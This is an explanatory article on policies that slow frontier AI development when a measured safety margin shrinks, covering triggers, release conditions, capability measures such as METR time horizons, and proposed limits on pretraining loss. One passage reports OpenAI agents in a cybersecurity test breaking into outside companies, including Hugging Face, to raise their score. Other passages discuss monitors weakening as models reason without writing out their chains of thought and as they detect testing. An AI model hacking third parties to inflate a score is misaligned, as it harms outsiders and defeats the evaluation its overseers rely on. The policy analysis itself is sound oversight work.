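# Slowing AI development when a measured safety margin shrinks

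## How a slowdown triggered by a safety margin works

Leading AI companies make each new model more capable than the last while also building the safeguards (tests, monitoring, security, training methods) that keep it from doing harm. Nothing ensures that the safeguards keep up. Since 2023 a number of researchers, and lately some company heads, have proposed rules that would tie the pace of capability work to the state of the safeguards. Under these rules, development must slow when the safety margin shrinks to a level fixed in advance. The safety margin is the measured distance between the current state of AI development and the point at which existing safeguards would no longer be adequate. The rules apply to frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far, and not to most other AI work.

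"Slowing AI development when a measured safety margin shrinks" is a description, not an established term. People who work on the idea speak of pacing, conditional pausing, common limits or safety buffers, sometimes with slightly different meanings. In the policy debate, a throttle is any measure that slows development gradually, whereas a pause stops it. Computer architects use "throttling" differently. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) uses it to mean slowing the chips themselves, for instance by restricting their memory bandwidth.

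In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic, places all AI systems on a single line of increasing power. A developer's "capability frontier" is the most powerful system it has built or deployed so far, and its "safety range" extends to the most powerful system it could build and deploy safely. The margin is the gap between them. Carlsmith presents this as a highly simplified model. A real system can be far ahead in hacking and ordinary in biology, so a single distance can't capture its margin.

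### The five parts of the loop

A complete slowdown rule has five parts: a measured safety margin, a trigger (the margin at which a slowdown must begin), a throttle on development, an authority that applies the throttle, and a release condition (what someone must show before the slowdown ends).

Suppose a country has one frontier company, and its main safeguard is a team of outside evaluators who test every new model before the company uses it. The company produces a significantly stronger model every 30 weeks, and the evaluators need 10 weeks to test it. The safeguard fails if a new model arrives before they finish testing the previous one, so the safety margin is the 20 weeks between the end of testing and the next model. The law requires a slowdown once the margin falls to 6 weeks. For a year or two, the margin stays above that level. Then the company's own models take over much of its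 research, and the interval between models drops to 16 weeks. The tests have also become harder to run and now take 12 weeks. This leaves a margin of 4 weeks, so the slowdown must begin.

A government agency, the authority in this example, orders the company to halve the computing power it uses to make models more capable. In the numerical scenario of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of computing power. Under that assumption, the order reduces research speed to about 71 percent of its previous level, the interval lengthens from 16 weeks to about 23, and the margin recovers to roughly 11.

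A rule that looked only at the current margin would lift the throttle at once, because 11 weeks is more than six. The company would go back to releasing a new model every 16 weeks, and the trigger would fire again. The release condition therefore has to use the margin that would exist after the throttle comes off. Suppose the law requires a margin of 8 weeks at full speed. The throttle then stays on until the evaluators use the slowdown to cut their testing time from 12 weeks to 8, with more staff, better tools or some of the computing power that the throttle has freed. If the company has bought more chips in the meantime, and full speed now means a model every 13 weeks, they must cut testing to 5 weeks.

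The evidence for lifting a slowdown would probably take the form of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given model is safe enough for a given use. According to *Safety Cases* (2024), such an argument might rest on control measures around the model, or on grounds for trusting a model that could do harm if it tried. A process for lifting a slowdown is harder to build than one for triggering it. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) separates "red-lighting", which halts progress, from "green-lighting", which approves the next step once safety has caught up. Carlsmith expects green-lighting to be especially awkward between countries, since they would struggle to evaluate models jointly without sharing algorithms and other secrets. Postponing the decision only partly avoids this problem, because if some development continues despite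 the halt and the halt cannot last long, someone will soon have to decide about the next step anyway.

The margin in the example collapsed because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models do a growing share of the work of building their more capable successors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a spectrum from long-standing uses, such as writing code to filter data, to models that build their successors with no human intervention or understanding. The further a company moves along this spectrum, the less warning a margin measured in calendar time gives, because development accelerates while the evaluators work.

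### What the rule compares, and what it slows

For a slowdown, it is more useful to define the margin by comparing the resources that drive capability with those available for safety (time, evaluators, computing power) than by measuring the distance between what a model can do today and some dangerous ability. The rule acts on the resources that drive capability because an agency can order a company to move chips to other work and see it happen soon afterwards, but it cannot create a hundred experienced evaluators by order.

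Computing power is the easiest of these resources to count. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, according to figures that Gan cites. Compute is an input to training, while pretraining loss is closer to a measure of the result, because it measures how badly the model predicts unseen text before its later training. A company with better algorithms reaches a lower loss with the same training compute, which is one attraction of OpenAI's proposal to base common limits on loss.

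Gan's paper turns the comparison of resources into a model. In its scenario, a company devotes half its computing power to capabilities research, 5 percent to safety research and the rest to customers. A regulator caps the monthly hazard, which is the chance that an irreversible loss of control over AI happens in a given month. The company runs at full speed until the hazard reaches the cap. It then throttles capabilities research just enough to stay at the cap and moves the freed computing power into safety research.

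The same model can express a margin in months. Without any protection, the hazard at the end of the scenario would be about 57 times the cap, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if all computing power goes into safety research, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The time available is 30 months: 18 for development at full speed, plus the 12 by which Gan supposes a country could delay without losing its lead to a rival. If safety research were only about half as productive as assumed, it would be impossible to keep both promises, limited danger and limited delay. They might conflict even if it were more productive than that, because development also needs computing power. The inputs are judgments by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that studies scenarios for advanced AI, and Gan says plainly that nobody has measured how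 much protection a month of safety research provides. The figures are therefore of little use as predictions, but they show that a margin in time depends on a rate of safety progress that the regulator has to guess.

Developers can also shift the balance toward safety without slowing capability research, by giving safety research computing power that would otherwise serve customers. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) finds that, with a fixed limit on what customers may lose, this does nearly as well as the best tested rule that also cuts capability research. It lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 51 percent. That is still a dreadful risk. Postponing development to learn first, a policy in the paper on risk ceilings, leaves a probability of 8 percent but delays development more.

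### Rules that look similar

Most companies' safety policies use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, fixed in advance, at which stronger safeguards are required. If the company installs the safeguards in time, development never slows. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) therefore grades policies for pausing development separately. One framework it examines, from the AI company Magic, provides for a pause "in the worst case" without an explicit threshold for starting one. Company promises of this sort only weakly resemble the loop, because they leave the trigger vague. More fundamentally, a capability threshold responds only to what models can do, while a margin can shrink without a new model if evaluators leave or a trusted defence turns out not to work.

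A permanent cap forbids training above a fixed size. It is simpler to run because it requires no measurement of safety, but developers cannot exceed it even if safety research produces better safeguards.

An unconditional pause starts and ends by decision, regardless of any measured margin. The best-known proposal for one is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which called on all AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Amodei later objected that the time would have been wasted because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. This is a good objection to a pause defined only by its duration, but a rule with a condition for ending the slowdown at least requires someone to say in advance what the time is for.

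### From a kill switch to pacing

Andrea Miotti, of the campaign group Control AI and the AI company Conjecture, proposed an early design with several of the loop's parts in *Taking control* (2023), written for that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain. In this emergency system, regulators would monitor frontier development to *detect* rising risk, raise an *alarm* when the risk passed an acceptable level, and *respond* by halting a training run or withdrawing a model from use. Every few months they would hold a drill, perhaps taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes, to find out how long a real halt would take.

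Alongside the emergency system, Miotti wanted two standing limits on training compute. Developers below a "danger threshold" could carry on as before, while those above it would have to convince a regulator, with positive evidence, that the risk was acceptably low. Only a proposed international consortium could build anything above a higher "moratorium threshold", initially 10^24 operations. Miotti expected the consortium to revise the thresholds, because better algorithms make a given amount of computing power more dangerous. The argument centred on the burden of proof. Miotti complained that under the voluntary company policies of the time, development went on until auditors found danger, whereas in nuclear power the operator has to show safety first.

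Unlike the five-part loop, the emergency response halts development completely rather than slowing it by degrees, and it provides little guidance on how to resume. Miotti conceded that experts did not know how to give positive evidence of safety, so a halt that waited for such evidence might never have ended. In *Coordinated pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed a more specific trigger, with the response beginning each time a model fails an evaluation for dangerous capabilities.

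In the summer of 2026, company heads took up the idea, which had previously appeared in think-tank papers. In June, Amodei asked for mandatory testing of models for risks that included loss of control and automated research, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into outside companies, including the AI model host Hugging Face, to raise their score. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its own model training and that development might have to slow so that society could prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

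On 28 July employees of the leading companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, an aim Carlsmith had described in March as "building the brakes". *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki among the signatories, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the text. The signatories did not ask for a slowdown then. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought this restraint made the letter possible, since people who disagreed about whether to slow down could all sign it. He also quoted Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who complained that the letter was "softpedaling"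 the danger. The letter gained wide agreement at the expense of detail, and specified no margin and no trigger.

A week later, the AI Futures Project tried to fill the gap with *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given capability level are developed within a jurisdiction. It offers four options, from a temporary pause to a maximum level of risk that outside assessors would enforce. One option comes close to a working feedback loop. Companies would have to reserve minimum shares of their computing power for customers and for published safety research, and the government would adjust those shares as it measures capabilities.

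On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown, citing the Hugging Face attack and the acceleration from recursive self-improvement. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. By that evening, the four biggest AI companies had all endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

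In the second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) asked for legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (waiting periods before a new model may help build later ones), and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei still rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic had also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, at its own discretion and without a published trigger. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the decision.

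One proposal in the November essay amounts to a margin rule. Once a model passes a set level of ability, its developer may not train or deploy it unless safety and security have improved to match. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project agreed the next day that governments should have the power to block models. But Lifland (2026) argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that using this power would require contested judgment calls because the science of risk assessment is still too weak. Lifland preferred limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research.

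## Choosing which safety margin to measure

A margin is a difference, so both of its sides have to be in the same unit:

margin = safeguard level − capability level

In the example of the company and its outside evaluators, both sides of the margin were measured in weeks. Real safeguards are more varied. Researchers might measure a model's capability by the length of the software tasks it can complete, and a monitoring system's strength by the share of sabotage attempts it catches. They couldn't calculate a margin by subtracting, say, 27 hours from 95 percent, because the two measures have no common unit.

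Scoring capabilities and safeguards out of 100 hides the fact that their points may not be equivalent. Suppose that over a year the capability score rises from 60 to 70 while the safeguard score rises from 75 to 80. The margin falls from 15 points to 10 if one point of safeguards offsets exactly one point of capability. If it offsets *k* points instead, the margin is *k* times the safeguard score minus the capability score, and over the year it changes by 5*k* − 10. For any *k* above 2, the margin grew. Whether the regulator slows development would therefore depend on *k*, which no experiment has measured. A composite safety score needs a conversion rate like this for each of its ingredients.

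Most people who design slowdown rules therefore avoid the subtraction. Some use judgment to set the capability level at which safeguards would fail, then measure only how far capability is from that level. Others convert that distance into time, or compare how much work AI does with how much people can oversee. A shared limit on pretraining loss is based only on a measure of capability.

### Distance to a capability threshold

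The margin here is the threshold minus the current capability, both measured in the test's unit. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, rank three kinds of evidence about capability from least to most accurate and costly: training compute, scores on general benchmarks, and evaluations that test directly for dangerous abilities such as help with biological weapons. A developer knows the training compute before training starts, but because algorithms keep improving, Toh and Jain would use it only to set a floor.

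A common yardstick for software and AI research is the time horizon, from the non-profit evaluator METR. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Understanding AI explains that METR hires programmers and times them on the tasks. One task, speeding up a Python tool for testing trading strategies, took people about eight hours. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR estimates their time horizons from the results. GPT-2's time horizon was about two seconds, and GPT-5's was about three hours.

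*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, reports that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. Time horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months.

The same update warns that capabilities are getting harder to measure. A test can separate two models only if at least one of them fails part of it, and the best models now fail very little. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) discussed METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of those it had guessed the human completion time instead of measuring it. The interval spanned about 3.6 doublings, or roughly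 two years of progress at the pace of the preceding years. A regulator with a trigger at 40 hours could not have told whether the model had passed it or was a year and a half short. For a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, METR gave only a lower bound of "at least" 16 hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes that figure and METR's remark that it was near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks.

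Adding longer tasks restores the scale for a while, but each new set takes more time to prepare than the last. Timing one person on a 27-hour task takes more than three working days. If the doubling continues, in less than ten months the tasks would need to be long enough to fill a person's working month. Company tests are also reaching their limits. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic lowered its confidence in its own assessment in its August risk report because its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to "saturate". A model may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

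Even a perfect test would measure only one end of the margin. The other end is the level at which safeguards fail, and nobody has shown that this happens at 50 hours or at 500. People have mostly described that level in words. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports thresholds from a two-day workshop with 20 participants. One is the point at which AI agents automate most of a company's research and engineering, meaning that the company would lose more productivity by giving up the agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. This definition is clear, but no company will run the experiment. The paper calls its thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action".

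### A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), which describes itself as a rough research note, does quantify the danger level. A company reaches it when AI makes its software progress three times as fast as it was in 2020–23. Software progress here means getting more capability from the same computing power, mostly through better algorithms. A company that used to halve the training compute needed for a given result every 12 months would reach the danger level when it halved it every four months. That is an eightfold gain in one year, which Forethought considers comparable to the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and it would start from models that are already very capable.

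By then it would be late to start preparing, so Forethought wants companies to look for two earlier warning signs:

- **AI has already doubled the pace.** The company makes three years' worth of software progress in 18 months, plausibly because of AI. For a company that used to halve its requirements every year, this means an eightfold reduction in 18 months. The long window guards against a lucky streak. If AI is very likely the cause, one year's progress in six months is enough.
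- **AI can do many research tasks alone.** A doubling gives no useful warning if progress then jumps straight to triple speed, so companies should also test new models on, say, ten research tasks. The test doesn't have to measure the speed-up. It has to be easy enough that a model which fails it could not plausibly triple the pace.

A company that sees either sign should pause unless certain protections are in place. Its security must withstand attacks by a well-resourced state and by the company's own best models. Alignment, confinement and internal monitoring must together prevent a misaligned model from corrupting the training of its successors. An outside organisation must sign off on high-stakes decisions, including any decision to improve capabilities rapidly. Forethought ranks other measures lower, including a stated speed limit and a commitment to use more than twice as much computing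 power to run AI for alignment work as for capability work. The speed limit has an exception for a company that would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious rival, and most companies believe they are in that situation.

This design deals with the units problem by treating safeguards as a checklist. The company uses the measurement only to determine when the checklist must be complete. The difficulty is that someone still has to decide whether monitoring is good enough, and Forethought leaves that open.

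Anthropic's safety policy has a similar threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the version in force since July. Anthropic crosses the threshold if it observes or expects capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if the cause is plausibly AI rather than, for example, more computing power. In early November, the company said in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

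### How METR measured the acceleration at Anthropic

On 5 November METR published the results of an unusually deep look inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the study's design. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had evaluators inside the company, doing the work of about two and a half full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

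METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence comes from an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including all developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

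METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It guessed that perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration came from AI, but called that judgment substantially uncertain. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

Readers can check only the weaker part of this case. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the material could speed up other developers, which is a plausible reason but would apply equally to almost any good measurement of research speed. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions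 could affect its future access to companies.

An estimate of "about two, possibly 1.3, possibly 3" is of limited use to a regulator, because the range begins well below Anthropic's threshold and ends at Forethought's danger level. When the uncertainty is this wide and the threshold is a single number, whoever writes the summary can choose which side of the threshold to report. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the company might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In a separate document, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's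 July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has now crossed it.

The doubling is in the growth rate of capability, which Cotra treats as the product of training compute and the efficiency of algorithms, so their growth rates add. If the two used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, total growth can double only if algorithms improve three times as fast. Cotra allows for other assumptions and for doubt about the cause, and estimates that algorithms are improving two to three times as fast. Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so speeding up algorithms two- to threefold requires speeding up labour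 four- to ninefold. Cotra raises this to about tenfold, because the easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster.

So the same company in the same month has sped up by a factor of two, three or ten, depending on the quantity measured. The factor for algorithms is the closest to what Forethought had in mind, and by that measure Anthropic may be near the danger level, not just at the warning sign. The factor also depends on the baseline period. Epoch AI, the research group behind the public index, finds that the best score began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so almost all of it falls after that acceleration began, while Forethought's ends before it. A legal trigger would have to specify both the quantity and the period.

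Asking staff is the easiest way to estimate the speed-up, and probably the least reliable. Anthropic employees informally estimate theirs at about twelvefold, which fits Cotra's calculation surprisingly well. But when Anthropic based part of its February risk report on a staff survey, METR (2026) found that the answers provided little evidence about overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people are badly calibrated on such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's more basic objection was that Anthropic had overlooked how far AI could accelerate research before fully automating it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is similarly sceptical of an earlier claim of fourfold productivity. Taken literally, the claim means that AI helps as much as if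 every technical employee could do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking, which Redwood thought very unlikely.

### Time left before a threshold

Dividing the distance to the point where safeguards would fail by the rate of progress gives the time left. The highest score on the public index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. If a regulator judged that point to be 28 points above today's best model, two years would remain at that rate.

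Time is attractive because a regulator can subtract the time that safeguards need from the time available, as in Gan's scenario. The answer can be alarming. Clymer and colleagues estimated in 2025 that most of the safety practices they considered need more than two years of preparation. A company starting from nothing today, with two years left, would have no margin at all. (How long a regulator takes to react belongs in the same sum.)

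The weak point is the phrase "at the current rate", because a straight-line projection assumes the pace stays constant. If the pace doubles every year, the 28 points take about 15 months instead of 24.

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project showed in November how unstable such estimates are. They try to predict when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. Less than three months earlier, under even their most aggressive model, there was less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) read METR's report as implying a 1.7-times speedup. The most bullish of the team had previously given the milestone an even chance of arriving before 2029. Now all of them expect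 it in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

Their update also uses several methods. Extrapolating the speed-up reported by staff gives mid-2028. Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation gives late 2027. Their fuller model, in which automation feeds back into progress, gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match METR's estimate, and a later date when they add a constraint from May. The same team's estimates of the time left before the same milestone therefore ranged, on a single day, from about three months to more than a year and a half. A rule could require the regulator to act on the shortest credible estimate, but it would often slow development, sometimes unnecessarily.

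Outsiders are in an even worse position because they see only released models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public scores could reflect a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the pace otherwise unchanged. That reading is hard to defend once Anthropic's internal models are included. A regulator that calculated the time left from public releases would have overestimated it.

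### The gap between AI work and human oversight

Another approach is to measure the margin by how the company works now rather than against a distant threshold. If AI does more research than people can check, the margin is gone, regardless of benchmark results.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measurements from which someone could build such a margin: how much of AI research and development AI itself performs, how well people can oversee and intervene in what AI agents do on the company's systems, and how the company divides its computing power. The company published a snapshot of all three, in which Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The measurement of computing power matters for a slowdown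 because it would show whether a company's safety work is keeping its share of that power as capability work speeds up.

The first two measurements can both be expressed as shares of work. Multiplying the share of research that AI leads by the fraction of that research nobody effectively reviews gives the share of all research that goes ahead without a human check. If people reviewed 90 percent of what Claude leads, 2.6 percent of Anthropic's research would escape review. If Claude led 60 percent of the research, people would have to review nearly 96 percent of a much larger amount of work to keep the unreviewed share at 2.6 percent. A slowdown rule could use this share as its trigger, and unlike a benchmark, it doesn't saturate when models improve.

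A simple count of unreviewed tasks misleads, because one unreviewed change to the training code may matter more than a thousand unreviewed charts. Understanding is also harder to record than approval. Clymer and colleagues ask developers to fully understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their models, and not to rely on AI to assess safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust it. A company short of reviewers will be tempted to let one model approve another's work, which would close the measured gap while the real one widened. The measure also misses dangers outside the company, such as a model helping a customer build a weapon.

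This is still the most promising of the three margins for a rule that has to start soon. Companies can take the figures from their own logs every week, and a change is easy to interpret even if people disagree about when superhuman researchers will arrive. It would work best alongside a capability test for misuse, with estimates of time left used to judge how urgently to prepare.

Its weakness is that every figure comes from the company. This is common in outside evaluation. For a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied primarily on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores and a questionnaire, and on background about earlier models. It added a few tests of its own over ten working days. Anthropic says it will let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor the three measurements. Such a check was planned for METR's autumn assessment,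 which was to cover how computing power is split between capabilities and safety. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped it midway, before METR reached any conclusion.

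## Using pretraining loss as a shared limit

Unlike a benchmark, pretraining loss doesn't saturate, because no model predicts text perfectly and even a small improvement lowers the loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, disclosed the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed shared limits on loss that no developer would cross until people can better understand and monitor AI. Twelve days later, on 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's losses and explained why a limit on loss would not be enough.

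### How to calculate the loss

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol, and at each position the model gives every possible next token a probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how researchers turn these probabilities into a loss. They look up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm of each one, and average the results. For a text of *n* tokens, where *p*₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, *p*₂ to the second and so on:

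loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

Suppose the test text is the line of code "return total / count", and the model gives its four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, and the loss is their average, 1.15. The last token accounts for half of the loss. A better model that gives this token a probability of 0.4, and the other tokens the same probabilities as before, has a loss of 0.80.

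On OpenAI's current test, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and OpenAI has since got below 0.8. Because loss is logarithmic, these differences look smaller than they are. A loss of 0.99 means the model gives the right token a geometric mean probability of 37 percent, while 0.91 corresponds to 40 percent and 0.76 to 47 percent.

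A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because a token it gives a high probability takes few bits to store. At a loss of 0.99, the average token takes 1.43 bits, and at 0.76 it takes 1.10. Pachocki thinks a model's intelligence comes mostly from training a better compressor, and that the other techniques in AI development mostly harness it.

Unlike a limit on training compute, a limit on loss also stays meaningful as algorithms improve. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Outsiders had assumed it used far more. A compute limit at that level would have allowed most of that year's models.

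### What Pachocki proposed

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the one-paragraph proposal in full. Before anyone uses a model at the next level of capability, developers would agree on how to evaluate it, how to look for weaknesses in its safety case, and what to disclose. They would also set a first limit, based on loss and other measurements, and each commit not to cross it until researchers reach an agreed, concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Further limits would follow in the same way.

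If the loss limit is treated as a slowdown rule, the margin is the gap between the best model's loss and the limit. A margin of zero triggers a pause, and reaching the milestone is the release condition. Developers could pretrain at full speed until the margin reached zero, so the rule would produce a series of pauses rather than a gradual slowdown.

Pachocki bases his case partly on the capabilities that lower loss has brought so far. OpenAI began to get groundbreaking mathematics from a model with a loss of about 0.76. Extrapolating from this, he expects "further transformative capabilities" once the loss is between about 0.70 and 0.68. He doesn't know what they will be, and warns that companies may not be testing for them. He also thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as early as 2027.

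The other part of the case is that safeguards will get worse. Companies now rely heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) found that models with a lower loss reason better without writing anything out, which leaves a monitor less to read. Pachocki also expects models to notice more often that they are being tested. If he is right, the safety margin shrinks as loss falls, both because models become more capable and because safeguards weaken. Few other capability measures track both changes.

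The range from 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast of where new abilities will appear. Pachocki did not say whether the first limit should be above, inside or below that range, and he did not specify the other measurements. The forecast is also rough. When OpenAI published its data, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would emerge at which loss (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

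Pachocki gave only an example of the milestone, "a successor to CoT monitors", meaning a new method to replace reading chains of thought. Someone could build such a method and find that it works badly, so a usable milestone would have to state what share of hidden sabotage attempts the new monitor must catch, and in whose tests. It would also need someone to judge the result, and Pachocki named no adjudicator, as Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. When critics raised problems, three OpenAI employees replied that the company was not making a specific proposal. That is a fair defence of a blog post, but the missing parts are the ones developers will find hardest to agree on.

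### A steeper fall since February 2026

How long a limit would take to bind depends on how fast the loss is falling, and OpenAI's figures suggest that the pace has changed sharply. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed them for METR. The figures cover 13 models, all tested on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's own code. The three researchers fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Before then the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. (They left OpenAI's internal model out of the fit.)

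Suppose developers had agreed on a limit 0.05 below the loss of the best current model. The time before they reach it is:

- at the old rate, 0.05 ÷ 0.022 = 2.27 years, or about 27 months
- at the new rate, 0.05 ÷ 0.156 = 0.32 years, or about 4 months

Twenty-seven months is roughly how long Clymer and colleagues thought most safety practices would take to prepare, but four months is barely enough to recruit the people. Starting from a loss of 0.76, OpenAI would enter Pachocki's range in about five months at the new rate and pass it in six.

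METR has since given a wider range, which Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports as roughly four to ten times the old pace, depending on how one fits the trend. If the old rate was 0.022 a year, models would reach a limit 0.05 away in three to seven months. The steeper line also covers less than a year of models, so one new model could shift it noticeably.

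One worrying explanation for the jump is that AI has begun to speed up OpenAI's research, as METR thinks it has at Anthropic. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests instead that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model known as Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company also had spare computing power by then, which let it train larger models in quick succession. Ordinary human research could account for the jump, and gw criticises METR for omitting this possibility.

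Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and any recovery looks dramatic after such a flat period. Anthropic's loss kept falling throughout that time. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This suggests that catching up explains much of the sevenfold figure but probably not all of it. The cause matters when setting a limit, because progress from catching up slows once the backlog of unused research runs out, whereas a speed-up caused by AI may well continue.

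Part of the change could also come from the test itself. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI concedes that its sample of unseen code is small. Recent models also train on more code, so a lower loss on a code test could overstate their general improvement. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers some reassurance on that point. Its main result, from 19 models with publicly available weights, was about the same whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or a mixture of other texts.

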